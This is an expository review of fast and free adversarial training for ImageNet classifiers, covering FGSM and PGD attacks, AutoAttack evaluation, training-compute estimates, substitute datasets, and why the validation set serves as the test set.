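# Fast adversarial training and the evaluation of robustness on ImageNet

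## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and ImageNet

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "whippet". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose weights (millions of adjustable numbers) are learned from labelled photographs. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network mislabels it. Adversarial training, the main defence, generates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. This is slow, and for some years it was too slow for most laboratories to use on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs that has long been the standard benchmark in computer vision. Researchers therefore developed procedures that need less computation, the best known being "free" and "fast" adversarial training.

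In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's prediction error, and found that a barely perceptible one was enough to change the label. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Theorists are still studying this weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same observation, that two images can look identical to people and still get different labels.

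*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why a change too small to see can affect a network. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who raises each input by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative shifts the sum by ε × m × n. This shift can be large even when ε is tiny, because n is large. A photograph at the usual input size has about 150,000 colour values, so with ε at 2/255 the sum shifts as much as if about 1,180 values of average weight had gone from minimum to maximum. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

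### The perturbation limit and the two accuracies

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation limit ε is the most that any value may change, written as a fraction of 255. At ε = 2/255, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to two units. This is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the size of the largest single change. Some papers write the same limit as ε = 2, others as 0.0078. Other attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, but work on fast training mostly uses the ℓ∞ bound.

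Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a stated attack alters the images within a stated limit. A network can have high clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network) on ImageNet in the normal way, and it reached a clean accuracy of 76.0%. When they attacked it at ε = 2/255 with 50 steps of projected gradient descent, a method explained below, its robust accuracy was 0.05%, or about 26 of 50,000 images. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score 0.1%.

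True robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change, but nobody can test them all. An attack may fail because the network is robust or because the attack is weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack may lower it.

### Training as a minimum over maxima

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. For a finite set of training images it reads:

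min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th training image and yᵢ is its correct label. All the weights of the network are written as θ, and δ is the perturbation, an array with one entry for every colour value in the image. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε keeps each entry between −ε and +ε. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability.

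For fixed weights, the inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss on each training example. The sum adds these worst-case losses over the training set. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that make the total as small as possible. Ordinary training is the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

If the inner maximum is small for an image, no attack within the permitted limit can fool the network on that image, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee makes the formulation attractive, but no practical method is certain to find the maximum for a deep network. In practice, the defender runs an attack, uses the perturbation it returns as an approximation of the worst one, and updates the weights on the perturbed image. All the fast methods aim to reduce the computation needed for this inner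 search, which is repeated for every image in every pass through the data.

### One step and many steps

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the weighted-sum argument:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL at each colour value shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only this sign and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one forward-backward pass, which evaluates the network once and computes the gradients. For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly.

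Deep networks are not linear, and the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size α, looks at the gradient again before each one, and returns to the permitted region after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε)

PGD-K is the attack with K such steps, and each step costs a forward-backward pass of its own.

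One colour value is enough to see the mechanism. Say it stands at 120, with ε = 4/255, α = 3/255 and a start at δ = 0. At the first step the gradient is positive, so the value rises by 3 to 123. All the other values in the image move at the same time, and the network then processes the altered image. Suppose the new gradient is positive again. The second step would carry δ to +6, beyond the limit, so clipping cuts it to +4 and the value ends at 124. Had the gradient turned negative after the first step, the second would have taken the value back to 120. FGSM would have gone straight to 124 in both cases, with no chance to notice the turn. (A second clip keeps the result a valid image: a value of 254 can rise by only 1, whatever ε allows.)

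Testing a network only against a one-step attack can greatly overstate its robustness. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, another ImageNet network, partly on one-step adversarial examples. At ε = 16/255, it kept 73.9% accuracy against the one-step attack used in training, but only 1.5% against the iterative version of the same attack. A network with no adversarial training kept 0.7% against the iterative attack.

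Robust accuracies are comparable only if they were measured with the same attack and the same perturbation limit. The same trained network, under the same iterative attack, scored 29.1% at a limit of 2/255, 7.5% at 4/255 and 3.0% at 8/255. Readers therefore need to know both the attack and the limit to interpret a figure such as "30% robust accuracy".

Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM examples were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. This score cannot be a correct measure of robustness, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. Their explanation was that FGSM uses the correct label to build its perturbation in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared under iterative attacks.

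### Targeted and non-targeted attacks

FGSM and PGD as given above are non-targeted: they push the image away from its correct label, and any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label t. It reverses the sign and puts the target in place of the correct label, so that the one-step version becomes

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

and the image moves towards t.

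In principle, targeted attacks are easier to resist than non-targeted ones, because they must produce a specific wrong label, while a non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The difference is large on ImageNet because 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and it is easier to make a classifier mistake one terrier for another than for a randomly chosen class. Shafahi and colleagues note that work on non-targeted attacks uses smaller perturbation limits for this reason. A higher robust accuracy against targeted attacks at 16/255 may therefore reflect a weaker defence than a lower one against non-targeted attacks at 4/255.

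That ordering holds for the best possible attack of each kind, but real attacks can reverse it. On the normally trained Inception v3 at 16/255, Kurakin and colleagues' iterative non-targeted attack left accuracy at 25.9%, while their iterative attack targeting the least likely class left it at 0.7%, even though the non-targeted attack has the easier goal.

### Restarts and AutoAttack

Depending on where it starts, PGD may end at a local maximum of the loss even though a higher one exists elsewhere in the permitted region. The usual remedy is to repeat the attack from several random values of δ within the limit. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every attempt, so restarts can lower robust accuracy but cannot raise it.

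How much restarts lower robust accuracy depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Restarts seem to add little on well-behaved networks. When Shafahi and colleagues used PGD-20 to attack a network adversarially trained on small images, ten restarts lowered its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 45.5%.

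Restarts don't help when every start fails for the same reason. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced such failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a network gives almost all its probability to one class, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its decisions, which can make a network look robust when it is not.

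Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that stay the same for every network, so that nobody has to tune them (or can neglect to):

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which compares the raw score of the correct class with that of a rival and divides by the spread among the top scores. Rescaling the scores therefore has no effect on it. This attack is targeted and tries nine rival classes in turn.
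- FAB, also targeted at nine classes, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into the wrong class.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Two of the attacks are targeted, but the test as a whole is non-targeted because any wrong label counts as a success.

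Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them. The network for small images by Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, so their trust in PGD was roughly justified for networks like theirs, though badly misplaced for some others. AutoAttack also reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network by Engstrom and colleagues to 27.6%, from a published 33.4% at 4/255. The test used only 1,000 images, but the standard error of about 1.4 points is too small to explain the drop. On the same images, the individual attacks gave robust accuracies ranging from 27.7% (targeted APGD) to 46.8% (Square Attack).

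Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack, so its scores are also upper bounds on true robust accuracy. But they come from the same test for every defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their AutoAttack scores, covered more than 120 models by 2022. The original papers on free and fast training predate AutoAttack and report accuracy under PGD.

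### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

"ImageNet" in this literature nearly always means ImageNet-1K, the subset that the organisers of an annual recognition contest fixed in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was built. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed the intended object. There are 1,000 classes, none of which contains another, and each image has one label. The training set has 1,281,167 images, with 732 to 1,300 per class. The validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, and the test set has 100,000.

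The organisers published the test images without labels, and an evaluation server scored the predictions that contestants submitted. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that researchers who want to evaluate a network themselves therefore typically use the validation set.

Much of the work on adversarial training was first done on CIFAR-10, a far smaller dataset than ImageNet. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all in colour and 32 pixels square (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet photographs vary in size and are usually shrunk and cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Each cropped image has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. ImageNet also has nearly 26 times as many training images, so a single pass through them puts about 1,250 times as many colour values through the network.

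## The cost of adversarial training on ImageNet, and whether a faster method is needed

Ordinary training runs one forward-backward pass on each minibatch (a small group of images) to find how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights. Training with PGD-K first runs the attack on each minibatch, which takes one pass for each of the K steps. It then runs one more pass on the resulting adversarial images to get the gradient for the weights, and updates them.

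Adversarial training with a K-step attack takes K + 1 passes per image, compared with one in ordinary training, and Shafahi and colleagues give the same count. The K attack passes must run one after another, because each step starts where the previous one ended. The weight update needs a separate gradient, because the last attack step changes the perturbation after computing its own. (Free adversarial training saves time by using one gradient for both purposes anyway.) Making the adversarial images once and storing them doesn't help, because the weights change after every minibatch, and images that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

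### Counting the passes

An epoch is one run through the whole training set. Training for E epochs on N images takes E × N × (K + 1) passes. With 90 epochs, a common schedule on ImageNet, and N = 1,281,167, the totals are:

| Training | Passes per image and epoch | Total passes | Epoch-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 115 million | 90 |
| One-step attack | 2 | 231 million | 180 |
| PGD-3 | 4 | 461 million | 360 |
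| PGD-10 | 11 | 1.27 billion | 990 |
| PGD-30 | 31 | 3.57 billion | 2,790 |

One epoch-equivalent is as many passes as there are training images, so an ordinary run of 90 epochs costs 90 of them.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) and *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) estimated the cost more roughly, by multiplying ordinary training time by the number of attack steps. This rule omits the extra pass, which hardly matters at 30 steps but would hide the whole cost of a one-step attack.

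The K + 1 rule is not quite right because it counts all passes as equal. In each layer, an ordinary training pass does three calculations of similar size: the layer's output, the gradient for its input and the gradient for its weights. An attack step doesn't require the gradient for the weights. If the software skips it, an attack pass takes about two thirds as long as a training pass, and PGD-K takes about 1 + 2K/3 times as long as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues' timings on small images fall between the estimates from this formula and the K + 1 rule. On CIFAR-10, PGD-7 took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training, compared with estimates of 5.7 and 8. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, PGD-2 took 2.5 times as long, compared with estimates of 2.3 and 3.

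Real ratios can also fall well outside this range. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues' PGD-2 run took 3.46 times as long as free training, which takes about as long as ordinary training, so the ratio was slightly above K + 1. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds for an ordinary epoch and 123.85 seconds for an epoch with PGD-20, using a ResNet-50 on an RTX 4090D, a consumer graphics processor (GPU). This ratio of 6.4 is far below both 21 and 14.3. It is probably a poor guide to ImageNet, because an ordinary epoch of 19 seconds on one card must have used a small dataset, where loading data and other fixed overheads may take up much of the time. K + 1 seems good enough as a rule of thumb for ImageNet.

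### The cluster runs of 2016 to 2019

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines for one-step adversarial training, which gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. Each machine processed 32 images at a time and made 16 of them adversarial, so the attack added an average of only half a pass per image. Training ran for about 150,000 iterations, the first 10,000 on clean images only, and took roughly 350 million passes, three times as many as an ordinary run of 90 epochs. About half of the excess came from the long schedule of 187 epochs. Delaying the adversarial images by 10,000 iterations saved computation, because the team could start many experiments from one partly trained network. They also tried training on iterative attacks, but found that it required a lot of computation and produced no robustness. They guessed that much larger networks might be necessary.

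Two years later, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow scaled PGD training to ImageNet. They used 53 workers with one P100 GPU each, of which 50 contributed gradients and three were backups. Training converged poorly when the workers updated the weights independently, so the team had to synchronise them, using 1,600 images per update. A run took about six days. The network, an Inception v3, was trained on clean images and on adversarial images made with ten attack steps. Against targeted attacks at 16/255, its accuracy was only 3.9%. Adding logit pairing, which penalises differences between the network's raw class scores for a clean image and its adversarial version, raised accuracy to 27.9%.

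Xie and colleagues used more steps and more hardware, training for 110 epochs with PGD-30, also targeted and at 16/255, on 128 V100s (the generation after the P100). A ResNet-101 took about 38 hours and a ResNet-152 about 52. By the K + 1 rule, each run needed 4.4 billion passes. The ResNet-101, with no defence beyond adversarial training, kept 49.7% accuracy under the same ten-step protocol in which logit pairing had kept 27.9%. Two groups had earlier reported that iterative adversarial training had almost no benefit on ImageNet, and Xie and colleagues overturned that finding with a better implementation and more computation.

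The number of steps depends partly on the perturbation limit. Xie and colleagues moved each pixel by one unit per step, so an attack starting from the clean image needed 16 steps just to reach a limit of 16/255. With a limit of 4/255 and steps of two units, an attack can reach the limit in two steps.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, copied Xie and colleagues' setting to test a training method meant to lose less clean accuracy. It gives each image its own perturbation limit, which grows when the network withstands the attack and shrinks when it doesn't. On a ResNet-50, the method raised clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7% but lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 from 35.8% to 22.7%. Their three runs took between 78 and 94 hours on 64 or 128 V100s.

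GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran. The table also includes a PGD-2 run that Shafahi and colleagues did as a comparison for free training.

| Run | Network | Attack steps in training | GPUs | Elapsed time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Inception v3 | 10 | 53 P100 | about 6 days | 7,600 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 30 | 128 V100 | 38 hours | 4,900 |
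| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 30 | 128 V100 | 52 hours | 6,700 |
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 30, plus 10 or 20 to set the limit | 64 V100 | 92 hours | 5,900 |
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 30, plus 10 or 20 to set the limit | 128 V100 | 78 hours | 10,000 |
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 30, plus 10 or 20 to set the limit | 128 V100 | 94 hours | 12,000 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 2 | 4 P100 | 174 hours | 700 |

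These figures allow only order-of-magnitude comparisons. The GPUs belong to different generations, the networks differ in size, and Kannan and colleagues report the time until training converged, while the others fixed the number of epochs in advance. Even the two most similar setups took different amounts of time. For the ResNet-101, Balaji and colleagues used the same type and number of GPUs as Xie and colleagues, with the same minibatch size and 110 epochs, but needed twice the time. Part of the difference comes from choosing the limit for each image. After the first 30 epochs, the method runs one or two extra ten-step attacks on every image, which adds between a quarter and a half to the total number of passes. Much of the difference remains unexplained, especially since Balaji and colleagues ran their training attacks in half precision, which should have saved time. The two groups used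 different software, which may account for some of the rest.

Shafahi and colleagues wrote that adversarial training on ImageNet "has only been within reach for research labs having hundreds of GPUs", citing runs that used 128 and 53 GPUs. Yet they trained their own PGD-2 network, in the last row, without a cluster, on one workstation with four GPUs. Training took just over a week, which is long for one network, and the network kept 36.3% accuracy against a non-targeted PGD-100 attack at 4/255.

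### The case for accelerated training

Papers that use an accelerated method on ImageNet often justify it in a single sentence. A typical example is *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), which presents RobNets, a family of architectures found by automatic search. It appeared the same year as free training and justifies using that method on ImageNet by citing the need for "hundreds of GPUs" over several days. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) adds that the cost "may be hindering progress" in applying robust networks to real problems.

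The argument for a faster method is that researchers must train new networks to show that a training method or architecture makes ImageNet classifiers more robust, and each network takes several times as much computation to train as an ordinary one. A comparison needs at least two such networks, and a study of design choices needs dozens. A smaller dataset isn't an adequate substitute, because results on small images may not carry over to ImageNet. A laboratory without a cluster therefore needs a faster method to study the question.

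Testing a claim about cause and effect clearly requires new networks. To test whether blocks that smooth a network's internal features make it more robust, Xie and colleagues trained one ResNet-152 with the blocks and another without, in the same way. Under PGD-10, the network with the blocks reached 55.7% accuracy and the other 52.5%. They could not have measured this 3.2-point difference with existing networks. They also compared several kinds of smoothing and had to train a separate network for each.

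*RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of robustness on ImageNet, generalizes this design. It compares networks that differ only in architecture, and separately networks that differ only in training technique, so a reader can attribute a difference in robustness to the thing that varied. Each additional architecture or technique increases the number of networks needed.

For *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet to find out which parts of an architecture affect robustness. They varied depth, width, activation functions and other components while holding the number of weights roughly constant. The effects were modest. A standard ResNet-50 kept 30.4% accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255, and the 20 variants in their main comparison ranged from 28.0% to 34.7%. Differences of this size are easy to miss when the networks also differ in training.

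Xie and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to train 150 networks with multi-step attacks. Their ResNet-101 run processed about 250 passes per second on each V100. Shafahi and colleagues found that a ResNet-101 takes 1.7 times as long to train as a ResNet-50, so a ResNet-50 should process about 420. Training one ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with PGD-3 would then take about 300 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on a machine with eight V100s. Training 150 of them would take about 45,000 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on the same machine. Peng and colleagues explored designs with fast adversarial training, whose 15 epochs of one-step attacks need a twelfth as many passes. They called it a "rapid indicator" and switched to slower training for the final networks, since a ResNet-50 from fast training had a lower AutoAttack score on RobustBench than one from slower training.

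The number of training runs is a strong argument for a faster method, but the compute needed for a single run is a weaker argument than it seemed in 2019. Adversarial training takes between three times (PGD-2) and 31 times (PGD-30) as much compute as standard training, depending on the number of steps, K, that researchers choose. Reducing K speeds up training but can lower robustness. On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues' PGD-7 network kept 22.8% accuracy under PGD-20, while their PGD-2 network kept only 17.1%. A faster method therefore has to outperform PGD-2 or PGD-3 with similar compute, which is harder than using less compute than PGD-30.

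### Questions that published networks can answer

Plenty of research on robustness involves no training. To show that a defence fails, one needs a network that uses it and an attack that works. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) showed this failure for logit pairing within months. Engstrom and colleagues downloaded the network that Kannan and colleagues had released and ran the released evaluation code. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy under targeted attack at 16/255 to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen wrong label on 98.6% of images. Logit pairing had made the loss surface bumpier around the test images, so attacks needed more steps to succeed, and ten steps were too few to show that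 the network was not robust.

The case also shows a limit of attacking released networks, since an attack tests only the network it is run on. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The attacked network was a residual network, while the original paper described an Inception v3. To find out whether logit pairing could work in another configuration, someone would have had to train a network in that configuration.

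New attacks, like refutations, need to be tested on robust networks, preferably varied ones. *DASH* (2025) tests an attack that combines several existing ones, using robust networks from RobustBench and 1,000 randomly chosen test images from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Published networks can also be used to study robust networks as a group. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares them with ordinary networks, without training any new robust ones, and includes 30 robust networks for ImageNet. Those 30 have robust accuracy of 26% to 64% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and clean accuracy of 50% to 84%. Where an ordinary network with the same architecture exists, the robust one has 8.5 to 20 points less clean accuracy.

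It is hard to tell from published networks why one is more robust than another, because they come from different groups and their training recipes tend to change along with the architecture. In a typical case, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four robust ImageNet networks with the same perturbation limit of 4/255. The ResNet-101 had a short training schedule, while the other three, all newer designs, trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts). If the newer designs are more robust, the cause could be either their architecture or their longer training.

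Published networks aren't independent of one another either. The same study took the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on RobustBench as of February 2025 and had to drop seven. Two were among the four networks already in use, two were smaller versions of those, and three built on their weights. The remaining 17 may be plenty for a broad sample, but they may not include a suitable pair for comparing training methods with everything else equal.

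Existing collections sometimes lack the robust networks a study needs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) needed seven convolutional networks robust to perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Salman and colleagues had already trained some of them, for 90 epochs with three attack steps. The study trained the remaining ImageNet networks with identical settings to make the whole set comparable. By the K + 1 rule, each new network took 360 epoch-equivalents of compute. Combining old and new networks this way saves compute and still gives a controlled comparison, provided that the earlier work reports its training settings in enough detail.

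### Smaller datasets as substitutes

Researchers with little hardware can also switch to a smaller dataset. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) say they used Tiny ImageNet because they had only one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU, and ImageNet needs several GPUs even with free or fast training. Tiny ImageNet has 200 of the ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, so each image has a twelfth as many colour values as a standard ImageNet crop. PGD training on it still took them 35 hours.

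Others reduce the number of classes and keep the images large. Imagenette has ten ImageNet classes and only 9,469 training images. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) used it with PGD-7 for 300 epochs. That takes about 23 million passes, a fifth of what ordinary training on full ImageNet needs. For the same purpose, *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

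Whether such results carry over to ImageNet is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues' own results are a warning. They trained networks with PGD and with fast adversarial training on three small datasets and attacked all of them with PGD-50 at 8/255, with ten restarts:

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, fast training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.1% | 46.4% |
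| CIFAR-100 | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 21.6% | 20.0% |

Fast training appears to perform much worse than the slower method on CIFAR-10, but slightly better on CIFAR-100, with the same architecture and image size. These differences are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. If the better method changes between two datasets this similar, neither result can settle which method is better on ImageNet.

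For PGD training, too, results on small datasets were a good guide to the method, while the early ImageNet experiments were misleading. Kannan and colleagues used it to reach 93.2% robust accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits), 44.4% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 3.9% on ImageNet. The perturbation limits differed, so the three figures aren't directly comparable, but the ImageNet failure was real, and a reader in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that the method doesn't scale. Xie and colleagues then made the same basic method work on ImageNet.

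Siddiqui and Breuel compared the datasets more directly. They replaced some layers of a trained network with new ones and retrained only those, to see which layers need adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the early layers mattered most. On Imagenette, later layers mattered somewhat more, and on ImageNet the middle layers also mattered a lot. They attribute the shift partly to the size of ImageNet, and they may be right, but they also changed several other things. On ImageNet they used fast training at 4/255 and no clean images, "to speed up the training process", while on the small datasets they used PGD-7 at 8/255 and, during adversarial retraining, half clean images. The faster training made the ImageNet experiment practical, but it also made the result harder to interpret, because the shift could come from the dataset, the training method or both.

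Some findings do transfer to ImageNet. Huang and colleagues found that making the last stage of a network shallower improves robustness, using a three-stage design of the kind common on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues later found a similar effect on ImageNet with four-stage networks. Replacing the standard layout with one that has a deep third stage and a single block in the last stage raised PGD-10 accuracy at 4/255 from 30.4% to 33.3%.

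So it makes sense to look for ideas and discard bad ones on a small dataset. Supporting a claim about ImageNet still requires at least a few runs on ImageNet, though perhaps not 150.

### Training costs in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still complain about the compute that adversarial training needs, even though they now have newer hardware than when the complaints began. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) describes adversarial training as "often limited by GPU cost", citing two papers, including one by Shafahi and colleagues from 2019. It measures the compute its own method needs per epoch on CIFAR-10, using an RTX 4090. For ImageNet, it reports that preparing a small auxiliary network on a sample of 10,000 images took about half a GPU-hour. Neither figure shows how much compute a full ImageNet run needs today.

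Training time is no longer much of a problem for adversarial training on small datasets. At the epoch times reported in *Ignition Phase*, 100 epochs of PGD-20 on a ResNet-50 take less than three and a half hours on one consumer GPU. *Ignition Phase* proposes replacing the first 10 to 30 epochs with ordinary training, which saves between 8% and 25% of the time. This is welcome, but few projects will need that saving to be feasible.

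For full ImageNet, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports two training times. Both are for CLIP, a network already trained on images paired with text, so adversarial training does not start from random weights. The smaller version, ViT-B/16, took about ten hours on a single A100 (the generation after the V100). The larger, ViT-L/14, took about six days on four A100s, or about 576 GPU-hours. Captioning the training images with another model took up to ten days on two A100s, or about 480 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the larger training run.

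Adversarial training from a pretrained network took ten GPU-hours, compared with 4,900 for Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101. Hardware doesn't explain most of the difference, since the starting point, the architecture and the training recipe also differ. At ten GPU-hours, a researcher with one data-centre GPU can now produce a robust ImageNet classifier overnight if starting from a pretrained network suits the question, but often it doesn't. In a study of architectures, for instance, each new design has to be trained from scratch because no pretrained weights exist for it.

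The price in dollars gives a rough sense of who still cannot afford these experiments. Suppose that a rented GPU costs two dollars an hour (a round number for illustration) and is no faster than a V100. Training the ResNet-50 with PGD-3 from the estimate above would then cost about $600. Comparing two methods, with three runs of each to account for chance variation, would cost $3,600, which many university groups can afford. The study with 150 networks would cost about $90,000. Newer GPUs are faster and should lower all three costs, but the ratios between them would stay the same.

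Networks have also grown. The three newer designs in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* trained for 300 epochs, and two of them are large models that need a lot of compute for every pass. With only two attack steps, 300 epochs would take as much compute as 900 ordinary epochs, ten times an ordinary run of 90. Competing at the top of the RobustBench ranking is therefore computationally demanding even on current hardware.

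In 2026, a laboratory with four or eight GPUs doesn't need free or fast training to produce one robust ResNet-50, or even a handful, because PGD-2 or PGD-3 can do it in days. Faster methods are still useful for people with a single GPU who must train from scratch, for searches through dozens of architectures or settings, and for experiments on large networks with long schedules. In a search, the faster method only has to rank the candidates correctly, since the few that survive can be retrained with a slower one. When the robust accuracy itself is the result, researchers have to weigh the time saved against whatever robustness the faster method loses.

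## Why the validation set serves as the test set

To find out whether a faster training method reduces robustness, researchers have to measure robust accuracy on images the network didn't train on. Papers on adversarial training usually use ImageNet's validation images because the official test set's labels are secret and its scoring server doesn't suit adversarial attacks.

### The hidden labels and the evaluation server

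The contest organisers announced in ImageNet (2012) that they would pick the validation images at random from 150,000 new photographs and use the rest as the test set. They also promised to remove any photograph that was already in the training set. The organisers confirmed in ImageNet (2017) that the classification data had stayed the same for years.

The dataset still comes with unlabelled test images. In Hugging Face's downloadable copy, *imagenet 1k*, every test image has the placeholder label −1. The organisers did publish the test labels for the first contest, in 2010, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. Those images are of little use now, because the organisers changed the list of classes in 2011 and again in 2012. Only 639 classes appeared in all five contests from 2010 to 2014.

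According to TensorFlow's dataset notes, contestants uploaded a text file with one line for each of the 100,000 test photographs. Each line listed five class numbers, ranked by confidence. The server counted a photograph as correct if any of the five matched its label. The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph may show several objects but has only one label.

ImageNet's challenge page still offers researchers the server, limited to two submissions a week. The organisers updated the test set in October 2019, so scores from before and after that date may not be strictly comparable.

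### Why the server cannot measure robust accuracy

The test server compares submitted labels with the correct ones. A PGD attack uses the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y), which depends on both the network's weights θ and the correct label y. The organisers keep the test labels private and don't have the researcher's weights, so neither side can compute this gradient. The attack also produces different images for each network, while the server scores predictions for one fixed set.

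Other kinds of attack need less information. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) distinguishes attacks that use the whole network, only its class scores, or only the predicted class. Even the last kind has to run the network on one altered image after another, so organisers who hold only a list of predictions can't run any of these attacks.

In principle, a researcher could get round the missing labels by attacking every test image using the network's predicted label in place of the correct one. If the network classifies an image correctly, the two labels are the same, so this is the usual attack. A misclassified image already counts as a failure, whatever the attack does. The researcher would then submit the original prediction where the attack failed and an arbitrary class where it succeeded, entering the same class in all five places. The score would be almost exactly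 the robust accuracy, since an arbitrary class is right about once in a thousand times.

Siddiqui and Breuel point out that when an attack pushes a misclassified image away from its wrong label, it can move the image to the right one, which inflates robust accuracy. They therefore used the correct label in their evaluation, which requires labelled images. Submitting the network's new predictions on the attacked images would be simpler, but it would not avoid this error.

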